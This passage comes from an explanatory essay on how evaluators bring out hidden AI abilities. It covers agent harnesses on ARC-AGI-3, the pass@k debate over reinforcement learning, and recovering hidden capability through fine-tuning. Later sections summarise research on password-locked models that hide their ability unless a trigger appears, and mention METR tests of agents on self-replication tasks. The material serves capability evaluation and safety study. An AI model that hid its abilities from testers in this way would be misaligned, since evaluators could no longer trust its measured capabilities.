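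The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 grids. Many games take far more than 42 moves. Of the games that GPT-5.5 finished consistently in *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the two shortest typically took it 157 and 213 moves.

OpenAI made two changes. It kept the reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record became too long, it replaced the older part with a summary instead of deleting it, which it calls compaction. The memory was hardly any larger, since the new limit was 175,000 tokens and almost every grid cell takes up one token.

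With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It produced a sixth as many output tokens, so it did not score higher by doing more work. It spent less time on each move because it no longer had to start again from nothing. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the new settings.

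Poor memory still explains only part of the low score. With its memory intact, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38% on the public games, below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester. Yet Zeng and colleagues got 95.35% from the same model on the same games. Their harness, Schema, requires the model to write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. They also reran any game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result, which must have helped somewhat. The model's parameters were the same for all three scores of 13%, 38% and 95%, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the first that GPT-5.6 Sol could not work out the games.

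### The gap in later models

ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward a model's visible replies, including any notes the model writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own memory features, which for OpenAI's models are the two settings just described. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the hidden games with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. On the games it solved with both, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

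Faisal gives both scores for two later models and the standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists each model's scores, gives 97.7% for Fable 5.2. It doesn't specify the harness, but the figure presumably comes from a run with the developer's memory features.

| Model | Standard harness | Developer's memory features | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 |
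| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 30 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) | 17 |

All four models score almost equally well in the right-hand column, where Fable 5.2 is behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Under the standard harness, their scores are more than 30 points apart, and Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Comparisons between models therefore need to hold the harness fixed. Many reports in September compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own coverage had done this. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, so the new model was far better than the old one even without the Provider Adapter.

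### More thinking time

Most recent models also have a setting for how much they reason before they reply. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels under both harnesses.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

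Under the standard harness, raising the model's reasoning from low to maximum more than tripled its score. With good memory, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered, and the model scored 34 points higher with no reasoning than it did with maximum reasoning under the standard harness. These games may be too easy to show the benefit of more reasoning, though, because a score of 97% has almost no room to rise.

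Under the standard harness, the model did worse with a little reasoning than with none. This may be because, when private reasoning is off, the model does its working in the visible reply, which the harness carries forward. At the low setting, some of that working moves into the private reasoning, which the harness discards. If so, the same setting can help or harm depending on whether the harness keeps the private reasoning, and a tester who tried only "none" and "low" could wrongly conclude that thinking time makes this model worse.

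Under the standard harness, the run with the most reasoning also cost less in total than the run with no reasoning ($26,098 compared with $49,791), probably because a model that thinks longer about each move needs fewer moves.

### A full record and the means to search it

Fox and colleagues, at Duke University, wanted to know which parts of a harness matter. They started with ordinary coding agents, which are models that can read and write files and run programs. They added PRO-LONG, which saves every grid, move and result to a log that the model can search with code. PRO-LONG doesn't summarise anything, so the log keeps details that might matter two hundred moves later.

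With the log, GPT-5.5's average score on the public games rose from 24.0% to 41.2%. Across three models, the average improvement was 18 points. The log helped most in games where the current grid doesn't reveal what is going on. In one, the player rewinds time to create "ghosts" that repeat earlier moves, so the player has to know exactly what those moves were. The log added little in games where everything relevant is on the screen.

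Fox and colleagues then took away the model's tools and restored them in stages. When GPT-5.5 had the log but could only read files, it scored 23.1%. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, adding the ability to run Python programs raised it to 38.3%, and adding the ability to write and edit files brought it back to 41.2%. So the complete log was of limited use until the model could analyse it with code.

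The model wrote that code itself. In a game where the player steers two blocks through a maze at once, it wrote a program to predict how both blocks would move, then used it to search for routes of more than 50 moves. The setup did not require this. The model scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. GPT-6 Astra did much the same when ARC Prize tried it with PRO-LONG. For a maze with guards, it built three programs, one each to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, and checked their predictions against what it saw.

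ARC Prize points out that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so these results should be credited to both the model and its tools. That is right for comparisons with people, but Python contains no knowledge of the maze. The model had to realise that the problem called for a search over the positions of both blocks.

More elaborate harnesses scored only slightly higher. Sergey Rodionov's WorldModeler gives GPT-5.5 about 600 lines of instructions, including an order to build and maintain a simulator of each game, and scored 45.1%. PRO-LONG scored 41.2% with about 30 lines and less than a fifth of the tokens. If the scores depended mainly on the designers' advice, we would expect removing 95% of it to lower the score by more than four points. Frieder attributes the scores of his own competition entries to many design and training choices rather than to any single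 component, but he had to fit a much weaker model onto limited hardware.

### A common interface or each model's own settings?

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which of these scores should count. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the official leaderboard should exclude special harnesses because the test should measure the intelligence of the model, not of the people who built software around it. People at the test centre get no strategy briefing or outside tools, and a future AGI should be able to manage without them too. Using a single minimal interface also makes models from different companies comparable. ARC Prize expects developers to build any sufficiently general technique into their models anyway, as happened with step-by-step reasoning.

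OpenAI replies that nobody can test a model in isolation, because every test also measures choices about memory, prompts and software. It trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and its coding product Codex both preserve it. A harness that deletes this reasoning therefore tests the model under conditions it was not trained for and its customers seldom encounter. OpenAI recommends that evaluators use the same settings as its products, which would raise its scores, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

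The Decoder reports that ARC Prize at first defended its approach, saying it avoided provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. By September, ARC Prize had decided to publish both kinds of score.

The same interface handicaps some models more than others. The standard harness seems to lower Gemini 4 Argon's score by 48 points and Fable 5.2's by only about 17. Its scores therefore reflect how well a model takes notes for itself as well as how well it works out a game. The foundation could fairly answer that its prompt tells the model that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn, so the model has been told how to keep its plan. Deciding what to write down is also arguably part of solving an unfamiliar problem.

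A human player remembers on move 31 what she was thinking on move 30, so using the developer's memory features makes the comparison with people fairer. Results with these features are also better evidence of what the model can do, because the features add no information about the game and only return what the model had already worked out. The standard harness is more useful for measuring how well a model performs without its developer's software.

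### Does the aid work on problems its designer had not seen?

Other aids supply some or all of the solution. The foundation released a harness that gets 100% on all 25 public games by replaying moves that people had made, to show how meaningless a score on those games could be. People had done all the problem-solving, as they had for Block's stored conversations. Most harnesses fall somewhere between this one and a plain memory, and you can't always tell from the code how much of the solution the designer supplied.

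Evaluators can check whether an aid supplies answers or removes an obstacle by testing the system with and without it on problems the aid's designer had not seen. The improvement should disappear if the designer had built the answers into the aid, but remain if the aid made up for something the system lacked, such as memory.

Before the launch, the foundation tried something like this by hiring researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then testing those harnesses on the whole public set. With a harness from Duke, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation took this kind of result as clear evidence that engineered harnesses do not carry over to new games, but these two examples don't quite support that. Neither game is among the three that the researchers started from, so the 97.1% looks like a case in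 which the harness did carry over. The two results do show that an aid can be decisive for one problem and useless for another, a difference that an average score conceals.

OpenAI's memory settings do much better on this test. The company developed them for its general products, and they raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points on 55 hidden games. Schema's designers could see the public games they tested it on, so its scores of 95% and 99% are weaker evidence, even if the method works well elsewhere.

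Fox and colleagues also tried PRO-LONG on NetHack, a dungeon game that can take more than 10,000 moves and ends for good when the character dies. Each agent played five games in a row, and PRO-LONG kept its log throughout. The log helped only modestly in the first game. Over all five, the average best score was 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it for GPT-5.6, and 11.3% against 5.1% for Kimi K3. The five games used the same random seed, so part of the benefit may have come from remembering the dungeon's layout. Even so, the same simple aid about doubled the scores of two different models in a game very unlike the coloured grids.

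NVIDIA (2026) first built its agent system, AVO, to write faster programs for graphics chips, then connected it to the ARC-AGI-3 games with new tools for playing them. Running on Claude Opus 5, AVO finished all 183 levels of the public games with a score of 100%. These included the game on which Opus 4.6 had scored zero with the Duke harness. NVIDIA describes the result as a rise from a 30% baseline, but ARC Prize lists almost exactly that score for Opus 5, probably from the harder hidden games. If so, the improvement on the public games was smaller. More interestingly, a system designed for one kind of long project also worked on a very different kind.

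To judge whether an ability belongs to the model, we also need to know which part of the system does the step being tested, because a tool can carry over to new problems without the model having the ability. A model with a calculator can do sums that the calculator's designer never saw, but it hasn't thereby learned to multiply. The calculator does the tested step in an arithmetic test, but in a test of working out unfamiliar games, a model with a calculator, a log or a programming language still has to work out the game itself. A supervisor program that notices when the model is stuck and suggests a new approach is harder to classify, because deciding when to abandon an approach is an important part of solving new problems. AVO, for example, has a supervisor that can step in when progress stalls.

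### Reporting how hard the testers tried

This matters particularly to evaluators who look for dangerous abilities, because someone else may find a better harness after the model goes on sale. Davidson and colleagues found that techniques of this kind usually need less than 1% as much computing as the original training, so many people can try them. They suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by introducing protective measures while the measured abilities are still somewhat below the dangerous level.

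One precaution is to try several setups. In 2023, researchers at the organisation now called METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, built four agents out of language models. They gave the agents tasks that a model might need to do to copy itself and keep running without human help. The agents could generally do the easiest tasks, such as finding a password among some files, but none could do harder ones such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet. However, the same team designed all four agents, so their failures may have had a common cause, as with the forty prompts that all omitted the same instruction.

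A report of a failure is therefore much more useful if it includes what the testers tried and how much they spent. ARC Prize publishes the cost of each run beside the score and labels the harness and the reasoning setting. It also discloses that its official runs stop a model on any level once it has taken five times as many actions as a typical person needs. Fox and colleagues report tokens weighted by price, the number of runs and the spread between them. The number of runs and the spread matter because GPT-5.5's score varied a lot from run to run.

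None of these figures includes the human work that went into the harness. Davidson and colleagues also leave labour out of their costs, although a designer's own problem-solving would enter through that labour. A 600-line prompt may cost only a few cents each time a model processes it, even if somebody spent weeks working out what to put in it. Evaluators could at least record how long the designers worked, which test problems they could see during that time, and how the score changed on problems they had not seen.

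## Does a rare success among many attempts show ability or luck?

Another way to look for a hidden ability is to let a model try the same problem many times. Software usually picks each token partly at random, so a model that fails on its first attempt may succeed on its hundredth. Researchers summarise the results with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

Making exactly *k* attempts at each problem gives a noisy estimate, because a single lucky attempt can change the result. In 2021 Mark Chen and others at OpenAI introduced a steadier method. The tester makes a larger number of attempts, *n*, counts the correct ones, *c*, and works out what share of all possible groups of *k* attempts would include at least one correct answer:

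$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The bottom of the fraction is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, and the top is the number of ways to choose only wrong ones. Suppose 2 out of 10 attempts at a problem are correct and *k* is 5. Of the 252 ways to choose five attempts, 56 include only wrong ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The tester then averages this result over all the problems in the test.

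A high pass@k can also come from guessing. Someone who guesses at random among four options has a 25% chance of being right each time, and a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Questions without options reduce the problem but don't remove it. Every answer on the AIME, a mathematics competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time in 256 attempts and 64% of the time in 1,024. A model that can narrow the range with rough reasoning would do better.

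### Training on answers that a program can check

Much of the research on repeated attempts is about reinforcement learning, the training that turns base models into reasoning models. In mathematics and programming, the model typically makes several attempts at each training problem, and a program checks the final answers or runs the code. The training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in correct attempts more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable. Nobody shows the model a solution, so it can learn only from its own attempts. Common versions compare each attempt's score with the average for the same problem. If every attempt fails, none scores above average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

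A higher score after this training could mean that the model has found new kinds of solution, or that it now reliably produces solutions it used to find only occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to distinguish these possibilities. They compared models before and after the training, using mathematics problems, programming problems and questions about images. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

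With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more. On Minerva, a test of mathematics and science, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Longer training widened the difference. The table shows the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model on 821 competition problems that were not in its training set.

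| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training only makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had, an effect researchers call sharpening. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, so pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, can detect a real expansion in what a model can solve.

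A model can improve on average and yet solve fewer problems over many attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that training can push success rates towards the extremes. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after training it solves one 60% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time. Its average score for a single attempt has risen from 5% to 30%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would have only a 23% chance of solving the second.

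### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Large values of *k* leave room for guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes, on problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. The base model had 25 such problems on GSM8K, and it reached at least one correct answer through sound reasoning on 24 of them. On the 2024 AIME, it did so on 5 out of 6, leaving out an unclear case. The base models also caught up on programming problems, which is stronger evidence against guessing because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

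Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version that another team had trained by reinforcement learning. When only the answer had to be correct, the base model caught up, as before. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME even after 1,024 attempts. The two models differed little on two easier mathematics tests and not at all on Minerva.

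The training rewarded only final answers, but it could still improve the reasoning. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, so on average the training reinforces it.

Wen and colleagues had too many attempts to read, so they used a smaller AI model to grade the reasoning. It checked each attempt several times, and they reviewed some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. But if it marked untidy reasoning as wrong, it would favour the trained model, since base models often write untidily. The result is plausible for the AIME, where a model given so many attempts could guess the right answer, but it doesn't explain why base models also catch up with trained models at programming.

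### Longer training and a little outside help

The training in these experiments may also have been too short or too narrow. ProRL, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and others, suggested that earlier studies had trained models in a single field and stopped before the models had really begun to explore. Wen and colleagues describe ProRL's results as mixed, since longer training produced new patterns of reasoning but also some loss in pass@k.

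In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead tackled the problems from which a model learns nothing because every attempt fails. They picked 10 problems that the model solved only after many attempts and 10 that it had not solved in 256 attempts. They fine-tuned the model on step-by-step solutions from a teacher model before starting reinforcement learning. They did this three times.

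Across five models and three mathematics tests, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. Reinforcement learning with the teacher's solutions raised it by 9.8 points. These results support Yue and colleagues' view that training a model only on its own attempts does little to widen the range of problems it can solve. They also show that about 20 worked solutions per round were enough to widen that range.

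### Old skills in new combinations

A model may be able to do each step of a problem but be unable to combine them. If training teaches it to combine them, it has gained a new skill, even though it could already do every step. Lifan Yuan and others argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning can do this.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found support for this using Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. After training, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, including some whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of problems in which solving the second requires the answer to the first. After training on these pairs, a four-billion-parameter model scored 69% on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after training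 on single problems.

Other experiments were less encouraging. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately almost always failed when a problem required both. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, their accuracy mostly stayed near zero. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning didn't help models with chains of three to five parts, even when they had the separate skills, unless their earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also suggests that practising single skills may not be enough, and reports that practising combined tasks improves the single skills too.

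So reinforcement learning seems better at extending a model's ability to combine skills than at creating that ability. This is a serious limitation for general problem-solving, because a new problem rarely comes with an example of which skills to combine.

### Similar results without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens a base model, the same effect should be possible without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by favouring whole answers that the base model already rates as probable. Their method aims to raise each answer's probability to the fourth power, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The software drafts part of an answer, picks a random point in it and has the model rewrite everything from there. It then uses the two versions' probabilities to decide which to keep, without checking whether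 either is right, and repeats the process many times.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 (competition problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks). The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Base model, less random choice of tokens | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Base model, Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% |
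| After reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% |

Most of the improvement came from making the choice of tokens less random. The full method added about six points on each test and needed roughly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and about as accurate. These results are good examples of latent ability in the strongest sense, because the parameters never changed and nobody picked out the right answers.

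The method works less well on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried it on 120 AIME problems with the base model Qwen3-4B-Base and found no consistent benefit. Reinforcement learning raised the same model's score from 10% to 19%.

To find out where that gain came from, they had the base model and the trained model write answers together. Where the two models ranked different tokens first, at about 4% of positions, they used the trained model's choice, and otherwise they sampled from the base model. This recovered about 90% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% on its own. But forcing in the word "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the trained model's habit of rechecking its work, cut the score to 4.5%, because the word helps only in the right places.

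The base model wrote 96% of the text, but that doesn't mean it had 96% of the ability. A chess player who gets a grandmaster's advice on two moves out of fifty may win a game she would otherwise have lost. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish whether reinforcement learning creates reasoning that the base model could never produce.

In 256 attempts, the base model and the trained model each solved about 61% of the problems, so Yue and colleagues' main finding still held in October 2026. The two models combined solved 67.5%, a clear improvement on the trained model, though the combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance.

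Most of this research used models with at most 32 billion parameters, because the training is expensive. Companies don't release the base versions of the leading commercial models, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for those models.

### How often does a model have to succeed?

Part of the disagreement is about how often a model must succeed to count as capable. Wang and colleagues propose defining ability by a model's chance of solving a particular problem in a single attempt. They count the model as incapable if that chance is below about 2.3%, the upper limit that the rule of three gives after 128 failures in a row. They count it as capable if the chance is at least 12.5%, because it would then average at least one success in eight attempts. They call anything in between transitional.

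By this definition, training can create an ability just by making each step more reliable. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵) and counts as incapable. If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, it solves the problem about 17% of the time and counts as capable, without having learned any new kind of step.

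Wang and colleagues tested this with four invented systems of calculation, one of them modelled on the rotors of an Enigma machine. The models practised only single operations, then tried problems that required two to five. Of the problems they had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% moved into the capable range, with an average success rate of about 60%. Some models also got worse at single operations they had previously done well. Practice on single steps may have been enough here, but not in *OMEGA*, because each problem stayed within one system and the models didn't have to work out which skills to combine.

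The five-step example also shows how researchers can agree about a model's behaviour and still disagree about its abilities. A model with a 0.24% success rate would probably fail 128 times in a row, so by Wang and colleagues' standard it lacks the ability until training creates it. Yue and colleagues used 1,024 attempts for the AIME. With that many attempts, the model would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, so by their standard it probably had the ability before training.

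### The range around a single score

A single score can hide a wide range of results even when the choice of tokens isn't random. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded test questions in several ways without changing their meaning, then gave every version to 13 models with the randomness switched off. The table shows GPT-4.1's results on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and SimpleQA, which has short factual questions.

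| Test | Right on every wording | Original wording | Average over wordings | Right on at least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.5% | 76.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% |
| SimpleQA | 25.0% | 38.3% | 37.4% | 49.2% |

The other models showed the same pattern. Their usual scores were close to the average, above strict accuracy and below best-of-many accuracy. The gap between those two measures depends partly on the number of wordings, because an extra wording can lower strict accuracy or raise best-of-many accuracy, but never the reverse.

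Strict accuracy is the better guide to what a user can rely on. Faghih and colleagues treat the best-of-many score as an estimate of the knowledge a model has but doesn't always retrieve, though it will include some lucky guesses. That score is also hard to reach in practice. When GPT-4.1 reworded SimpleQA questions for itself and gave one answer to each, its score rose by 2.4 points, far less than the 11-point gap between its original and best-of-many scores.

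### When a rare success should count

The best-of-many score is hard to reach without a way to recognise the right answer. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight. Thirty attempts will include a correct answer 98% of the time, and a reliable checking program can find it. Software tests can do this for code and proof checkers for mathematics, so even a very low success rate can be useful on open mathematics problems. No such program exists for a question such as whether a company should enter a new market. The seven wrong answers may look as good as the right one, and a person who can't tell them apart gains little from asking eight times. The model can still produce the right answer, but it can't solve the problem reliably, either alone or with that person's help.

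The number of attempts also needs a limit. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a particular answer of 100 tokens would turn up about once in 10⁵⁰⁰ attempts. If that counted as ability, every language model would be able to solve every problem that has a written solution, and the word would be uninformative. A limit of a thousand attempts is arbitrary, but it is possible to run that many.

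A rare success is stronger evidence of ability the less likely it was to happen by chance. Getting an AIME answer right once in 1,000 attempts is no better than picking numbers at random. But a model that writes a correct 100-token proof once in 1,000 attempts has done something that sampling tokens at random would practically never produce, even allowing for the many ways to word the proof. The model must already have most of what it needs to find the proof, although it is far from finding it reliably.

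## Do fine-tuning and readings of internal activity reveal an ability or add one?

A model that fails a task a thousand times in a row may still succeed after a little fine-tuning. Researchers may also find the right answer in the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes to produce each token), even though the model never gives that answer. Both findings suggest a latent ability, but the fine-tuning may have taught the model the task, and the program that decoded the internal activity may have computed the answer itself.

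### Models with a known hidden ability

To measure how well a method reveals hidden abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. They train such models and call them model organisms, a term borrowed from biology.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a certain sentence, the password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. In the programming task, a model with seven billion parameters behaved like one with a billion unless the prompt included the password. The researchers knew the model's real ability from its score with the password, so they could measure how much of that ability each elicitation method recovered without the password.

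The experiments used programming problems, competition mathematics, explanations of bugs in code, multiple-choice questions from MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge) and a toy task made of simple functions. When the answers were long, fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One solution can't teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer conveys much less than a page of code and is easier to memorise.

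The effect also spread between subjects. Solutions to one category of mathematics problem unlocked the other categories, and when a model's programming and mathematics abilities were both hidden, examples of one also helped with the other. This often worked even when each subject had its own password. This spread is hard to explain as teaching, since the examples contained nothing about the other subject.

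The quality of the examples mattered a lot. When the solutions came from Llama 7B, a fairly weak model, the locked models became better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their scores with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise good answers. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming. It did much worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model that hardly ever solved a problem, because there were too few successes to reinforce.

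Real hidden abilities may be harder to bring out than those Greenblatt and colleagues studied. They locked most of their models by fine-tuning, which further fine-tuning might easily undo. On the toy task, they therefore compared these models with others that were locked from the start of training. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, though they eventually did. The researchers also gave most of the models extra practice at the hidden skill beforehand, which may have made it unusually easy to recover.

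In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and with steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it works. They tested these methods on password-locked models and on a new type of model designed to be harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both types, but steering failed. On programming, only fine-tuning worked for the new type. Combining techniques seemed to help, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access.

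So *d*, the probability that a method brings out an existing ability, depends on both the method and the task. If a tester found that some prompts worked on multiple-choice questions and assumed they would work as well for programming, they would put far too much weight on a failure at programming.

### How small a change is enough

Another way to tell whether training reveals an ability or teaches one is to limit how much the training can change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), researchers trained only a small fraction of a model's parameters, chosen at random. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

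If each parameter uses 16 bits, a common format, 100 of them can hold 1,600 bits, the same amount as 200 characters of plain text. That is too little to hold a mathematics course, so most of what the model needed for the improvement must have been in the parameters that the training didn't change. But the improvement may not have been in reasoning. Kojima and colleagues found with yes-or-no questions that a large rise in a score can come from getting a model to answer in the right format.

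Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to measure the information a model takes in during training. A latent ability and an absent one can produce the same score beforehand, and both can produce the same score afterwards, but the path between the two scores may be very different. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), is:

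$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1};\, x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

Here *x* is a question, *y* is its correct answer and *n* is the number of training examples. ℓ is the model's loss on question *i*, measured after training on the earlier examples but before training on that one. The loss is 1 bit if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 50%, and 2 bits if it gave 25%. *L* is the fully trained model's average loss on new questions. EDL therefore adds up how much worse the model did on each training example than the fully trained model does on average on new questions.

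Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, with a surprise of 2 bits per question, and training reduces this to 0.2 bits for both. The first model reaches 0.2 bits after a single example, so its EDL is 1.8 bits. The second improves steadily over a thousand examples, so its EDL is about 900 bits. A tester who looked only at the scores before and after training could not tell the two models apart.

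A single example can make such a difference because it may show what kind of answer the trainer wants. The right response to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example is enough to decide between them. Memorising random answers gives an EDL of about zero because it doesn't help with new questions. Learning the answer format does add to EDL, usually near the start of training, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer and ignoring phrases such as "The answer is".

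*Bits That Count*, published in 2026, applied this measure to several families of models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and sometimes took only a few bits from one example. Controlled experiments confirmed that the difference depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

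However, a model that can already add in base 10 may need little more than the sentence "In base 9, carry at nine instead of ten" to add in base 9. Whether it could do so all along is partly a matter of definition. The same difficulty affects claims about general problem-solving. A habit such as trying a different method when stuck might take very little information to teach and still make a large difference on unfamiliar problems. A small EDL shows that the model already had most of what it needed, but it may have lacked the part that made the rest useful.

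### The same training on a model without the ability

A more direct check is to give the same training to a comparable model that lacks the ability. If that model also succeeds afterwards, the training was enough to teach the task, so the original model's improvement is weak evidence of what it could do before. If the comparison model still scores near zero, the original model must have had something the other lacked.

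In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took copies of the OpenLLaMA models saved at various stages of pretraining and fine-tuned them all on the same problems. On the GSM8K word problems, the weakest copies still scored near the bottom of the scale, while copies from later in pretraining improved. Although the study had a different purpose, its results show that the fine-tuning examples alone were not enough to teach school mathematics.

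The weakest copies did score slightly higher on some tests, which Snell and colleagues attribute mainly to trivial patterns in the training examples. This is another reason to have a comparison model. If the comparison model gains three points and the model under study gains thirty, about three of the thirty probably have nothing to do with the ability.

The comparison model also needs to be similar in other ways. An early copy is worse at nearly everything, including English, so it may fail to learn the skill from training that would have taught it to a model with better English. Models trained from different random starting points would be a closer match. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that models of the same size can perform very differently on a task because of random choices made in training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly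 from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), which studied ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, reports that the difference is nearly all-or-nothing for many tasks, with some models solving the task reliably and others failing completely. A pair of such models, one that succeeds and one that fails, would be almost ideal for this check, but training a leading commercial model ten times would be extremely expensive.

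If testers conclude that the comparison model lacks the ability because it failed their tests, their reasoning is circular, since they set out to check whether failing such tests shows a lack of ability. They can be more confident that the model lacks the ability if its developers left the relevant material out of its pretraining.

When no suitable model exists, researchers can test the original model on things the fine-tuning couldn't have taught it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) did this with the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary in biology that gives each term an identification number. The numbers are essentially arbitrary, so learning some helps little in working out the rest. After fine-tuning on part of the list, the model was correct on 5.8% of 379 other terms that it had previously got wrong.

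The researchers had also sampled many answers from the model before fine-tuning it, to see whether it ever produced the right number. It did for about 40 of the 379 terms, and most of the later successes were among those. The model barely improved on the rest. The fine-tuning had made some rarely retrieved facts easier to retrieve but had added almost no facts beyond those in the lessons.

### Forecasting what a larger model will do

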